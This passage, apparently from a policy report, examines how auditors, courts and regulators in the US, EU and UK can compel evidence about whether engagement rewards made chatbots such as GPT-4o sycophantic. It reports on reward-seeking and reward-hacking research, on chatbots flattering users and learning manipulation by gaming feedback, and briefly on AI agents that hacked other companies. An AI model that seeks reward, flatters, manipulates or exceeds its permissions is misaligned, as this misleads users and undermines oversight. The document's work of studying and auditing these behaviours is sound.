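The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning across checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. Højmark and colleagues also tested an open model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, which suggests that the test measures something real.

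But what a model pursues can differ from what its training rewarded. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the program learned to run right. Someone who studied only what the program pursued would never learn about the coin. Similarly, a thumbs-up reward could make a chatbot flatter people out of habit, without giving it any beliefs about graders, and its grader gap might be zero. Another chatbot might flatter because it believes that graders like flattery, even if no grader ever rewarded it for that. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what graders prefer, not by its actual history of rewards.

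Outsiders could run this test only on models they can fine-tune. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning, and from January 6, 2027, even existing customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs.

### When the company retires the model

All these tests require a model that is still available, and companies regularly withdraw old ones. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, their providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service used for the test.

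OpenAI is withdrawing GPT-4o in stages. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists February 17 as the shutdown date for "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API's name for the version used in ChatGPT. The last two versions in the API will shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice of that shutdown, although it promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less.

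Those last two versions date from August and November 2024, before either GG or HH. Until mid-January, outsiders can still measure how much GPT-4o flattered people before those updates, but no longer how much the updates changed that.

A company can keep a copy of a model after retiring it. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. But OpenAI decides whether to offer this and, unless the law requires it, whether to keep a copy at all. Anyone can save the weights of an open model.

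*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some admirers of GPT-4o were trying to preserve it by using the API to train imitations. An imitation might sound much like GPT-4o, but its weights come from a different training process, so they are not evidence of what OpenAI rewarded. It might also flatter more or less than the original.

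Saved replies are more useful. If someone had sent ChatGPT the same 1,000 prompts every week in the spring of 2025 and saved the dated replies, anyone could now measure the flattery in them, or any other trait people later suspected. New questions can't be put to a retired model, so the prompts should include some conversations in which the user objects to a correct answer, to test whether the model gives in.

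## What United States regulators and courts can compel

Saved replies can show that a chatbot changed, but the reasons are in the company's records, which outsiders usually need legal power to obtain. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has that power, as do state attorneys general and people who sue. They can generally obtain existing records, but it is much less certain that any of them can make a company run a new experiment, such as a removal test.

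### What each of them has to show

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to file special reports and answer specific questions in writing, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* explains that these orders allow broad studies without a specific enforcement action. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court wrote that an agency may demand such information out of "nothing more than official curiosity". The demand must still be within the agency's authority, reasonably definite, and relevant.

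To investigate possible wrongdoing, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand under Section 20 of the same act. The FTC must have reason to believe that the recipient may have relevant material, and it must describe the conduct under investigation. The demand can require documents, physical objects, written answers and testimony. The recipient can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. An auditor comparing how seven companies use engagement data would want a 6(b) order, but a civil investigative demand would suit her better if she suspected that one company had lied about its training.

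State attorneys general get similar powers from their own consumer protection laws. Florida's attorney general needs reason to believe that someone has violated the state's law before issuing a subpoena. If a company challenges a subpoena in New York, the attorney general must show authority, relevance and some factual basis for the inquiry. OpenAI's public admission that GPT-4o had become sycophantic would probably be enough in either state.

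In a lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other, a process called discovery. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows discovery of any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, which side has the information, and whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.

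What a plaintiff alleges therefore affects what evidence she can obtain. If she claims only that OpenAI failed to warn her of a known danger, the company can argue that its reward weights are irrelevant. That argument is much weaker if she claims that the company designed GPT-4o to maximize engagement. So a claim about a trait's origin may be worth making even when she could win without it, provided she has a factual basis for it.

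Most of the ChatGPT cases are in state courts, which have their own rules. Bernard and Hendrix count nine state courts set to consider many of the same claims by attorneys general. One judge's refusal to order a record released wouldn't bind the other eight courts.

Evidence is harder to get from a company that isn't a party to the case. Plaintiffs in three cases against Meta sought documents and testimony from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly about how well those companies' models write. A magistrate judge denied their request in September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026). An auditor who traces a chatbot's sycophancy to another developer's model could have similar difficulty getting evidence from that developer.

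### What the FTC asked chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to respond and mostly covered the period from January 2022. The order concerned "AI companion" products, but its definition includes any program that can simulate human-like communication by offering, for example, advice or entertainment. That seems broad enough to include ChatGPT.

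Much of the order is about engagement. The FTC asked how each company makes money from its product and whether it had linked revenue to measures of use. It asked for plans to make chats longer or more frequent, and for every feature or practice designed or likely to have that effect. It also asked for the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of daily minutes per user, by age group. The upper percentiles would show how much time the heaviest users spend, which OpenAI's published average for teenagers doesn't.

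The FTC also requested research into whether a product affects the length or frequency of chats or overall engagement, and it defined research to include A/B tests. Companies had to give the dates, methods, number of subjects and findings. If OpenAI's A/B test of HH measured return visits, as its employees said, this request should cover it.

When a company had assessed a version's possible harms before launch, the FTC asked for the metrics and thresholds the company used, the fixes it considered and rejected, and the job title of whoever approved the release. The FTC also asked for all documents about concerns that employees had raised over negative effects. Its definition of a document includes Slack messages, so the request would probably cover messages in the channel that OpenAI's Model Behavior team reportedly set up to discuss sycophancy.

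The FTC asked how companies trained and fine-tuned their models, but its order didn't name reward models, reward weights, checkpoints or losing candidates. For most questions, a company had to produce only documents "sufficient to show" the answer, so it could describe its use of thumbs-up data in a page or two and leave out the reward weights. An auditor writing a new order should name each of these records.

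The public may never see the answers to the 6(b) order, because the FTC said it would report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. Its report was still forthcoming in June 2026, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026). Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the study would inform enforcement but signaled that the agency would be cautious at first. Commissioner Meador had written that targeted investigations could follow if warranted. The FTC could therefore use the study as a basis for sending one company a civil investigative demand for information that the 6(b) order left out.

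### What companies object to

The FTC's order and the rules of discovery suggest how an argument over each kind of record would go:

| Record | In the FTC's 2025 order? | Objection to expect | How the auditor can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test results | Yes, if they concern engagement or harm | Burden, user privacy | Remove names and ask only about specific releases |
| Reward models and weights | Only a description of training | Trade secrets, relevance | Let only approved experts see them, and plead a claim about training |
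| Checkpoints and losing candidates | Not named | Trade secrets, burden | Test them on the company's own computers |
| Training data | A description | Privacy, burden, trade secrets | Inspect it in a secure room or take a sample |
| Messages | All those about employees' concerns over harm | Attorney-client privilege | Ask for a list of withheld documents and challenge doubtful entries |

A company can't withhold a record from discovery just because it contains a trade secret. Rule 26 lets a judge set conditions on the other side's access to the record. For a reward model, the judge could let an approved expert submit text for scoring but give the expert no other access to the model.

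OpenAI objected on privacy grounds in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. After Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI (2025) argued that the disclosure was out of proportion to the needs of the case. She refused to reconsider. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that OpenAI hadn't shown a risk to users once it had removed identifying details and a protective order limited access. Privacy is an even weaker objection to a reward probe, because an auditor can write the test conversations herself.

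OpenAI also objected that most of the logs were irrelevant. The publishers pointed out that Anthropic had offered 5 million pairs of prompts and outputs in another copyright case without filtering them for relevance. OpenAI (2025) replied that the judge in that case had never had to decide whether such wholesale production was appropriate. An auditor studying flattery can answer the relevance objection better than the publishers did, because she needs both the replies that flatter and those that don't to calculate how often the model flatters.

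Courts can sometimes compel companies to share their lawyers' messages too. In November 2025, a magistrate judge rejected a claim of privilege and ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share messages about deleted training datasets, Law360 reported. But a magistrate judge also largely rejected a series of plaintiffs' requests to expand discovery against the company, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*.

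### Could a court order a test?

Courts have long held that a party to a lawsuit must hand over the documents it has but generally doesn't have to create new ones. Extracting figures from an existing database usually counts as handing over existing documents. If OpenAI has stored the results of HH's A/B test, a judge could order it to produce a table of return rates, even if nobody has made one before.

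Rule 34 lets one party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" another's documents, electronic information and physical things. Model weights are electronic information, so the rule plausibly covers testing a saved model. California, where many of the private suits over ChatGPT are pending, has nearly the same wording in its own code.

Judges already apply such rules to ordinary products. In *Mirchandani v. Home Depot* (2006), a case about a ladder, the court weighed the need for a proposed test against the damage it would do to the evidence. A reward probe does no damage, because an expert can score a million replies without changing the model. It also costs little, apart from setting up secure access.

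A company could reasonably object that the committee that added testing of electronic information to Rule 34 in 2006 wrote that it didn't intend a "routine right of direct access" to another party's computer systems. A judge might therefore want evidence that existing records can't answer the question. OpenAI's goblin investigation would help the auditor, because the company would have trouble arguing that it can't compare rewards for flattery in the same way.

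The copyright case is the nearest precedent among AI cases. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI proposed a "sandbox", a tightly controlled set of computers in one room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search its training data, and the court ordered the company to create it. Letting experts score text with a reward model in such a room would go a little further, because the publishers' experts were searching stored data, not running a model.

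A removal test is much harder to justify under Rule 34, because the rule lets the requesting party test what exists and a removal test requires creating a new model. The rule also doesn't clearly require the company to do the training. A judge could perhaps let the plaintiff's expert retrain a saved checkpoint on the company's machines at the plaintiff's expense. At $3 per processor-hour, six runs the size of those in Meta's heart experiment would cost about $110,000 to $220,000. That might be proportional in a case brought by several states, but hardly in a dispute over one subscription. The company could still object that retraining exposes its data and code and takes its engineers away from other work.

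The FTC's position is similar. A 6(b) order already forces a company to write new narrative answers to the agency's questions, but the statute mentions reports and answers, not experiments. A company ordered to retrain a model would probably challenge the order in court. The agency can obtain more in a settlement, where the company agrees to the terms. For example, its 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid requires testing of certain biometric systems the chain might use in the future.

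A company may also run these tests for its own defense. If its expert testifies about a removal test, the other side can examine the underlying data, but the company may be able to keep an unfavorable result secret as work its lawyers commissioned for the case. A favorable test that a defendant publishes during a lawsuit is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and an auditor should ask how many other tests the defendant ran, though she may not get an answer. In the copyright case, the publishers asked for OpenAI's own evaluations from after the litigation began, or at least a list of the ones it was withholding. The court denied the request but left them free to try again.

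### What discovery looks like in practice

The copyright case shows how much a lawsuit can reveal. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal and 88 million logs from before it added a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Internal messages became public in September, and *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* (Katz, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had described AI products as already "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. The GPT-4o plaintiffs could learn a lot from staff messages about thumbs-up data if those messages are as frank.

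The lawsuit also shows how long it can take to obtain evidence. In a motion for sanctions filed on July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) counted at least fourteen earlier motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences over this evidence. They mainly accuse OpenAI of concealing its ability to search its own data. OpenAI's lawyers told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the training data efficiently. In May 2025 an OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco, swore that it had no mechanism for searching large sets of chat logs for specific content. The publishers say that Monaco's second deposition, in April 2026, revealed that OpenAI had already run such searches, partly through an internal effort called Project Giraffe, and that it held 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. The main period for gathering evidence had ended six weeks before that deposition.

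The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations and compressing tens of billions more into an unsearchable form. In May 2025, Wang had ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers say deletions continued, and that OpenAI therefore had to replace over a million of the 20 million conversations selected for the sample. When OpenAI first produced the sample, an AI tool had made 19 billion redactions.

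OpenAI called the accusations "blatantly false" in a statement to PYMNTS (*OpenAI Accused of Lying to Court in Newspaper Lawsuit*, 2026). In its formal response in August, it argued that the publishers had based their motion on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterization of events (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). In one earlier incident, the publishers lost search results stored in the sandbox. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the publishers had requested the change that wiped a folder structure and that no data was lost.

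Judge Wang called the heavily redacted logs "unusable" and ordered a second deposition of Monaco after finding him poorly prepared for the first. Her rulings are better evidence of obstruction than the publishers' accusations, but they don't establish that OpenAI lied.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20-million sample, to find that the logs showed substantial copying, and to tell the jury so. The court doesn't seem to have ruled on the motion as of early December. OpenAI was still relying on the sample on October 23, when it argued that its expert had found only 24 verbatim copies in it, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

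The replaced conversations matter more for measuring rare behavior than common behavior. Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 20 percent of the sampled conversations, but did so in 40 percent of the million that OpenAI replaced. The true rate would be 21 percent, which is only slightly higher. But if that million had contained 24 verbatim copies and the replacements none, the count would have doubled. An auditor measuring flattery could probably still use such a sample, but one looking for a few dozen dangerous replies might not be able to.

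She should also ask early on which tools and tests the company already has, and get the answer under oath. If the publishers are right, they spent months searching the data themselves because they believed OpenAI couldn't. In a case about sycophancy, she would ask whether the company has ever scored flattering replies with its reward model and whether it has trained versions of the model without user ratings.

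### Records that nobody had to keep

In federal cases, a company must preserve evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which includes suspending routine deletion of relevant records. Before then, it can usually delete old candidate models to save space.

Rule 37 limits the penalty for a company that loses electronic evidence it should have kept. If the loss harms the other side and the evidence can't be replaced, the judge can order a remedy for that harm, such as barring the company from using what remains. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost evidence was unfavorable only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of it. Deletion by an engineer's routine cleanup script probably wouldn't show that intent. Destroying records with the intent to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

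It is unclear when OpenAI should have expected a suit over HH. The company withdrew the model in late April 2025 amid wide publicity, and the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued over ChatGPT that August. The copyright suit was already under way, but OpenAI only had to keep evidence about copying for it, not every version of GPT-4o.

That suit may have saved some useful evidence anyway. OpenAI told the court it keeps data for 30 days after it is marked for deletion. HH reached users on April 24, so conversations they deleted over the next few days should still have existed on May 13, when Wang ordered the company to preserve its logs. If OpenAI complied and the logs still exist, they contain HH's replies to real people. OpenAI says it later restored users' control over their deleted chats, so the GPT-4o plaintiffs would need to find out what it kept.

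Records can be hard to get even after a court orders a company to produce them. Authors suing Meta over its use of pirated books say that the court has twice ordered it to produce logs of the commands its engineers typed, and that it has produced none from its servers. Meta says it is still searching, according to PayAuthors' *Authors say Meta has produced no server command logs from its torrenting* (2026). Similar logs from a training run could show which reward weights an engineer set.

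AI laws don't seem to fill the gap. Congress hasn't passed a general law requiring developers to keep reward models, checkpoints or A/B results. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. A second California law requires developers to post a summary of their training data, and a third requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. None of the three requires a company to keep the reward that made its chatbot flattering. New York's RAISE Act, which also concerns catastrophic risks, is due to take effect in January 2027.

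A regulator that wants these records should therefore ask the company to preserve them long before the regulator is ready to demand them. A short letter naming the release, its reward models, the checkpoint from before each change and every losing candidate would make it hard for the company to claim later that it hadn't expected anyone to need the records.

### How a judge would test the evidence

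The auditor or another expert has to explain the audit's result in court. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone can test the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards govern its use, and whether experts in the field accept it.

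A reward probe does fairly well on these questions. Reber and colleagues published their method and tested it on cases where they knew the answer. An expert can also estimate its error rate on the company's own reward model by probing features that shouldn't matter, such as whether a reply starts with a vowel. If 2 of 40 such features appear to change the reward, the method's false-positive rate is about 5 percent. Influence functions would do less well, since removing the examples they flagged often had little effect on the trait.

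Judges also consider how far an expert's conclusion goes beyond the data. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of experts who had relied partly on studies of mice, because a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between evidence and opinion. Courts in cases about toxic chemicals often distinguish general causation, whether a substance can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it made this person ill. The research on open models mostly addresses the general question, so an expert who used findings about Olmo 3 to draw conclusions about GPT-4o would be making much the same leap as the experts in *Joiner*. The expert would also need tests of OpenAI's own models.

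State courts may apply other tests. California judges ask whether the relevant scientists generally accept a new scientific technique. That could be a problem for the newest methods of searching a reward model for hidden biases, which date only from 2026. A controlled comparison of models trained with and without a signal is easier to defend, because scientists have long relied on controlled experiments.

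A court can also exclude expert evidence for reasons unrelated to the expert's method. In October 2026, Judge Sidney Stein struck a supplemental expert report in the copyright litigation and barred the authors from relying on a study of how AI output affects the market for books, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). OpenAI says it asked for this because the authors' lawyers hadn't disclosed that they had funded the study. Anyone who commissions a reward probe for a lawsuit should disclose who paid for it and every version of the test the expert ran.

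## What European and British regulators can compel

Regulators in the European Union (EU) and the United Kingdom have broader powers in some respects than American courts and agencies, which can usually obtain a company's existing records but probably cannot order a new experiment. Depending on the law, European and British regulators can demand a written account of what a model is meant to optimize, technical access to the model, or a live test. But each law covers only certain chatbots and certain kinds of harm, and regulators have barely begun to use the newest powers.

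### What developers have to write down

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as GPT-4o, and for AI systems, the products that contain them, such as ChatGPT. Since August 2, 2025, developers that offer a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Open-source models are mostly exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

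*Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation, which depend on the model's size and risk. The developer has to describe its training methods, its main design choices and the reasons for them, the type and provenance of its data, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For a model with systemic risk, it also has to cover alignment and fine-tuning.

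A developer can comply with this requirement without telling an auditor much. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes a form with a suggested length of a few hundred words for the description of training. Its sample answer describes a model that learned to predict the next word and was then trained on human preferences to become more useful. That description would fit a model trained on users' thumbs-up ratings as well as one trained on the choices of paid experts.

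The word "designed" is another limit. OpenAI didn't design ChatGPT to mention goblins, so a truthful document could have left that behavior out. And a company that used return visits only to choose among finished candidate models could argue that it hadn't designed any of them to optimize return visits.

OpenAI will probably never have to comply with the duty for GPT-4o. The European Commission says providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, and the last versions of GPT-4o are due to leave OpenAI's API more than six months before that deadline.

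### Asking questions and testing the model

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The European Commission's most useful power for an auditor is in Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it request documentation and "any additional information" needed to assess whether a developer complies with the Act. If a company writes in its documentation that its model is designed to be helpful and safe, the Commission could check this by asking for every reward signal in the final training run and its weight. The Commission has to give a purpose and a deadline for the request, and it can fine the company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

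Article 92 of the EU AI Act also lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the answers it received under Article 91 weren't enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lists the access that the European Commission may demand for an evaluation. This includes the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' tests. Otherwise, the company could see the evaluators' prompts and perhaps prepare the model for them.

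This is far more access than outsiders normally get, but it may be the wrong kind, because an auditor can't always tell from a model's weights whether a product metric influenced its training. The auditor would rather have the reward model, the checkpoint from before the metric entered training and the rejected candidates. A company could object that none of these is part of the model it sells. The Commission could reply that the company's own employees have access to them, but the regulation doesn't make clear who would be right.

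The company might also invoke the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A candidate that only employees tried is therefore better protected than one the company A/B tested on users in the EU.

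Neither article mentions requiring a company to train a new model. If the Commission's experts had the weights, they could perhaps fine-tune a copy, but that wouldn't be a removal test.

The AI Office also has powers over finished products, and the EU strengthened those powers through an amendment in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by 12 or 16 months but didn't undo any rule already in force. Ordinary chatbots are generally not high-risk, so the delay makes little difference here.

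According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office is now the only authority that supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with a few exceptions. That should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The office can copy records, question staff, inspect premises in the EU, and order a company to explain a system and give access to it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. On-site inspections may not reveal much about a company whose training team works in San Francisco, but the office can also inspect remotely.

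It can also order a company to keep any data and documents needed to check compliance. American law doesn't generally require developers to keep reward models or losing candidates, so this may be its most important power in practice. But the order must come before the company deletes the material.

### A ban that may not depend on origin

The AI Office can use its powers over products only to enforce the Act, so it needs a rule that a sycophantic chatbot might have broken. The most likely one is Article 5's ban on AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if such a technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. The technique must impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant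 harm.

Because an effect is enough, a regulator may not have to prove that a metric selected for flattery or that anyone wanted it. The word "purposefully" leaves some doubt, since it could mean that somebody has to intend the manipulation. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines, which don't bind the EU's courts, take the broader view. Their example is a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or because such techniques can game reinforcement learning from human feedback. On this reading, flattery would have the same legal status whether a thumbs-up reward favored it or it spread as a by-product.

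The ban would still not cover most flattery. When ChatGPT told a user that a soggy cereal cafe had potential, it probably didn't impair anyone's judgment or cause significant harm. The ban would be much more likely to apply to a chatbot that persuaded people with delusions to stop taking their medication. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or poverty and so distort people's behavior in a harmful way. That ban also applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, and it doesn't require a manipulative technique.

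The behavior's origin could affect the penalty, because authorities have to consider whether a violation was intentional or negligent. For a large company, the maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5's ban has applied to all AI systems, however old, since February 2, 2025. It therefore covered GPT-4o's April 2025 update, even though OpenAI may never have to document the model. The Act's penalties didn't apply until that August, months after OpenAI withdrew the update.

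### Explaining algorithms under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the Commission more direct powers to ask how an algorithm works. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must explain, on request, the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. "Testing" plausibly includes A/B tests. The Commission can also inspect a company's premises, have staff explain its algorithms and business practices there, and order access to its databases.

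Researchers can also get data by applying to a national regulator, often Ireland's because many of the companies have their European headquarters there. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, and their project must concern systemic risks in the EU or how companies reduce them. Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 mention A/B test results as an example of data that researchers may request. The company has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request, for instance because it would expose trade secrets, and must propose an alternative.

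This would suit a study of sycophancy very well, but most chatbots aren't clearly covered. The DSA applies to services that carry or store information from their users, or that search the web, and a chatbot that only writes its own replies doesn't easily fit either description. The DSA is easier to apply to chatbots inside designated services, such as Grok on X, Meta AI on Facebook and the AI answers in Google Search.

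ChatGPT is a borderline case because it can search the web. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. The strictest duties apply only once the Commission designates the service, and at the start of 2026 it was still considering whether to do so. A designation might cover only the search feature, in which case OpenAI could argue that flattery in an ordinary conversation falls outside it.

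### What the Commission used against TikTok

The European Commission's case against TikTok shows what evidence the Commission might use against a chatbot. The Commission opened the investigation in February 2024 and published its preliminary findings on addictive design two years later. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) cites infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. The main charge is that TikTok didn't adequately assess how these features could harm its users.

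The Commission drew on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to several requests for information. It also interviewed experts, including specialists in behavioral addiction. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission cited scientific research showing that constantly rewarding users with new content may lead to compulsive behavior and weaken self-control. The Commission criticized TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it.

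The Commission didn't have to prove that TikTok adopted infinite scroll because it raised a metric, and this evidence doesn't prove it. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess risks diligently, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against those risks. A company can break both rules with a feature whose harmful effects it never intended. Late-night use is much better evidence that TikTok had a warning sign it should have examined than that the app caused harm, since people who already sleep badly may open TikTok more.

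A further finding in November is closer to a claim about a metric. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even if the videos are about sadness or body image. Engagement there directly determines what that user sees next, whereas a thumbs-up reward usually affects a chatbot less directly, because it changes a model that everyone uses.

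Both sets of findings are preliminary, and TikTok has called the first a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A fine could reach 6 percent of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

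If ChatGPT had been under the same duties in April 2025, OpenAI's admission that its launch process included no test for sycophancy would have been good initial evidence for a similar case. The Commission could have won that case without establishing whether thumbs-up ratings caused the flattery.

### Tests on demand in the United Kingdom

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. It can require a company to provide information or to "obtain or generate" it, so a company can't refuse just because no document exists yet. Ofcom can also require a company to let it watch remotely, in real time, as the company demonstrates an algorithm or runs a test. It can interview staff, enter premises, and appoint an outside expert at the company's expense. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

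A reward probe seems to fit these powers well, since Ofcom could watch the company score the replies. It is less clear whether Ofcom could order a removal test, which takes much more work.

The Act's limited scope is a bigger obstacle. Ofcom said in 2024 that the Act applies to chatbots that search several websites or databases, let users share content or their own chatbots with each other, or can produce pornography. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. But flattering an adult is not illegal, and Ofcom can demand information only for its work on online safety. Ofcom would have a stronger basis for demanding information if a covered chatbot encouraged children to harm themselves. Services that children are likely to use must also assess features that affect how much children use them, which would give Ofcom a reason to ask about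 engagement metrics.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has the power that comes closest to ordering an experiment. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can require a company to perform a specified demonstration or test, and to vary its usual conduct for some or all of its users. In effect, it can order an A/B test, for example of a less flattering version of a chatbot.

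But the CMA can use this power only for its work on digital markets, which focuses on companies with "strategic market status". To give a company that status, the CMA must find that it has substantial and entrenched market power in a particular digital activity, and the investigation can take nine months. In October 2025 it designated Google in general search, including AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. The CMA would also have to connect the test to a competition concern or a rule for that company, and sycophancy doesn't fit either well.

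The CMA's consumer protection powers apply to many more chatbots. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide for itself whether a company misled consumers and to fine that company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. If a company falsely told British users that it didn't train its chatbot for engagement, the CMA could demand the company's records, but it couldn't use its power to order tests.

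### What regulators have done so far

European and British regulators have already used several of these laws on chatbots, though for other reasons:

| Law | Chatbots within reach | Known use on a chatbot or its developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Most major chatbots offered in the EU | Requests for information to model developers from August 2026 |
| Digital Services Act | Those inside designated platforms and search engines | Questions about Bing's AI features in 2024; an investigation of Grok on X in 2026 |
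| Online Safety Act | Those with web search, sharing between users or pornography | An investigation of X over Grok in 2026 |
| CMA's digital markets powers | Those within a designated activity, such as Google's AI Mode | No publicly known test |

Both Grok investigations concern sexualized images. In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. A regulator can therefore require a company to preserve a chatbot's records while the regulator decides what to ask for.

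The AI Office has been more cautious. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the Office's "first tool of choice" and says it keeps its formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

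Since then, security incidents have taken up much of its attention. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, and notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). There is no public sign that the AI Office has asked any company whether a product metric made its chatbot sycophantic, or evaluated a model to find out.

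Staffing is one reason to expect little from the AI Office soon. It had more than 125 employees in 2025, and they also work on policy and research funding. According to a European Parliament summary, the Commission is to give it adequate staff, money and technical resources, but the summary gives no amounts. A reward probe needs few people, however, and the AI Office can hire outside experts and recover its costs if it finds a violation. Finding suitable experts may be harder, because the Commission has to consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and many people who can audit reward models have worked for the companies that build them.

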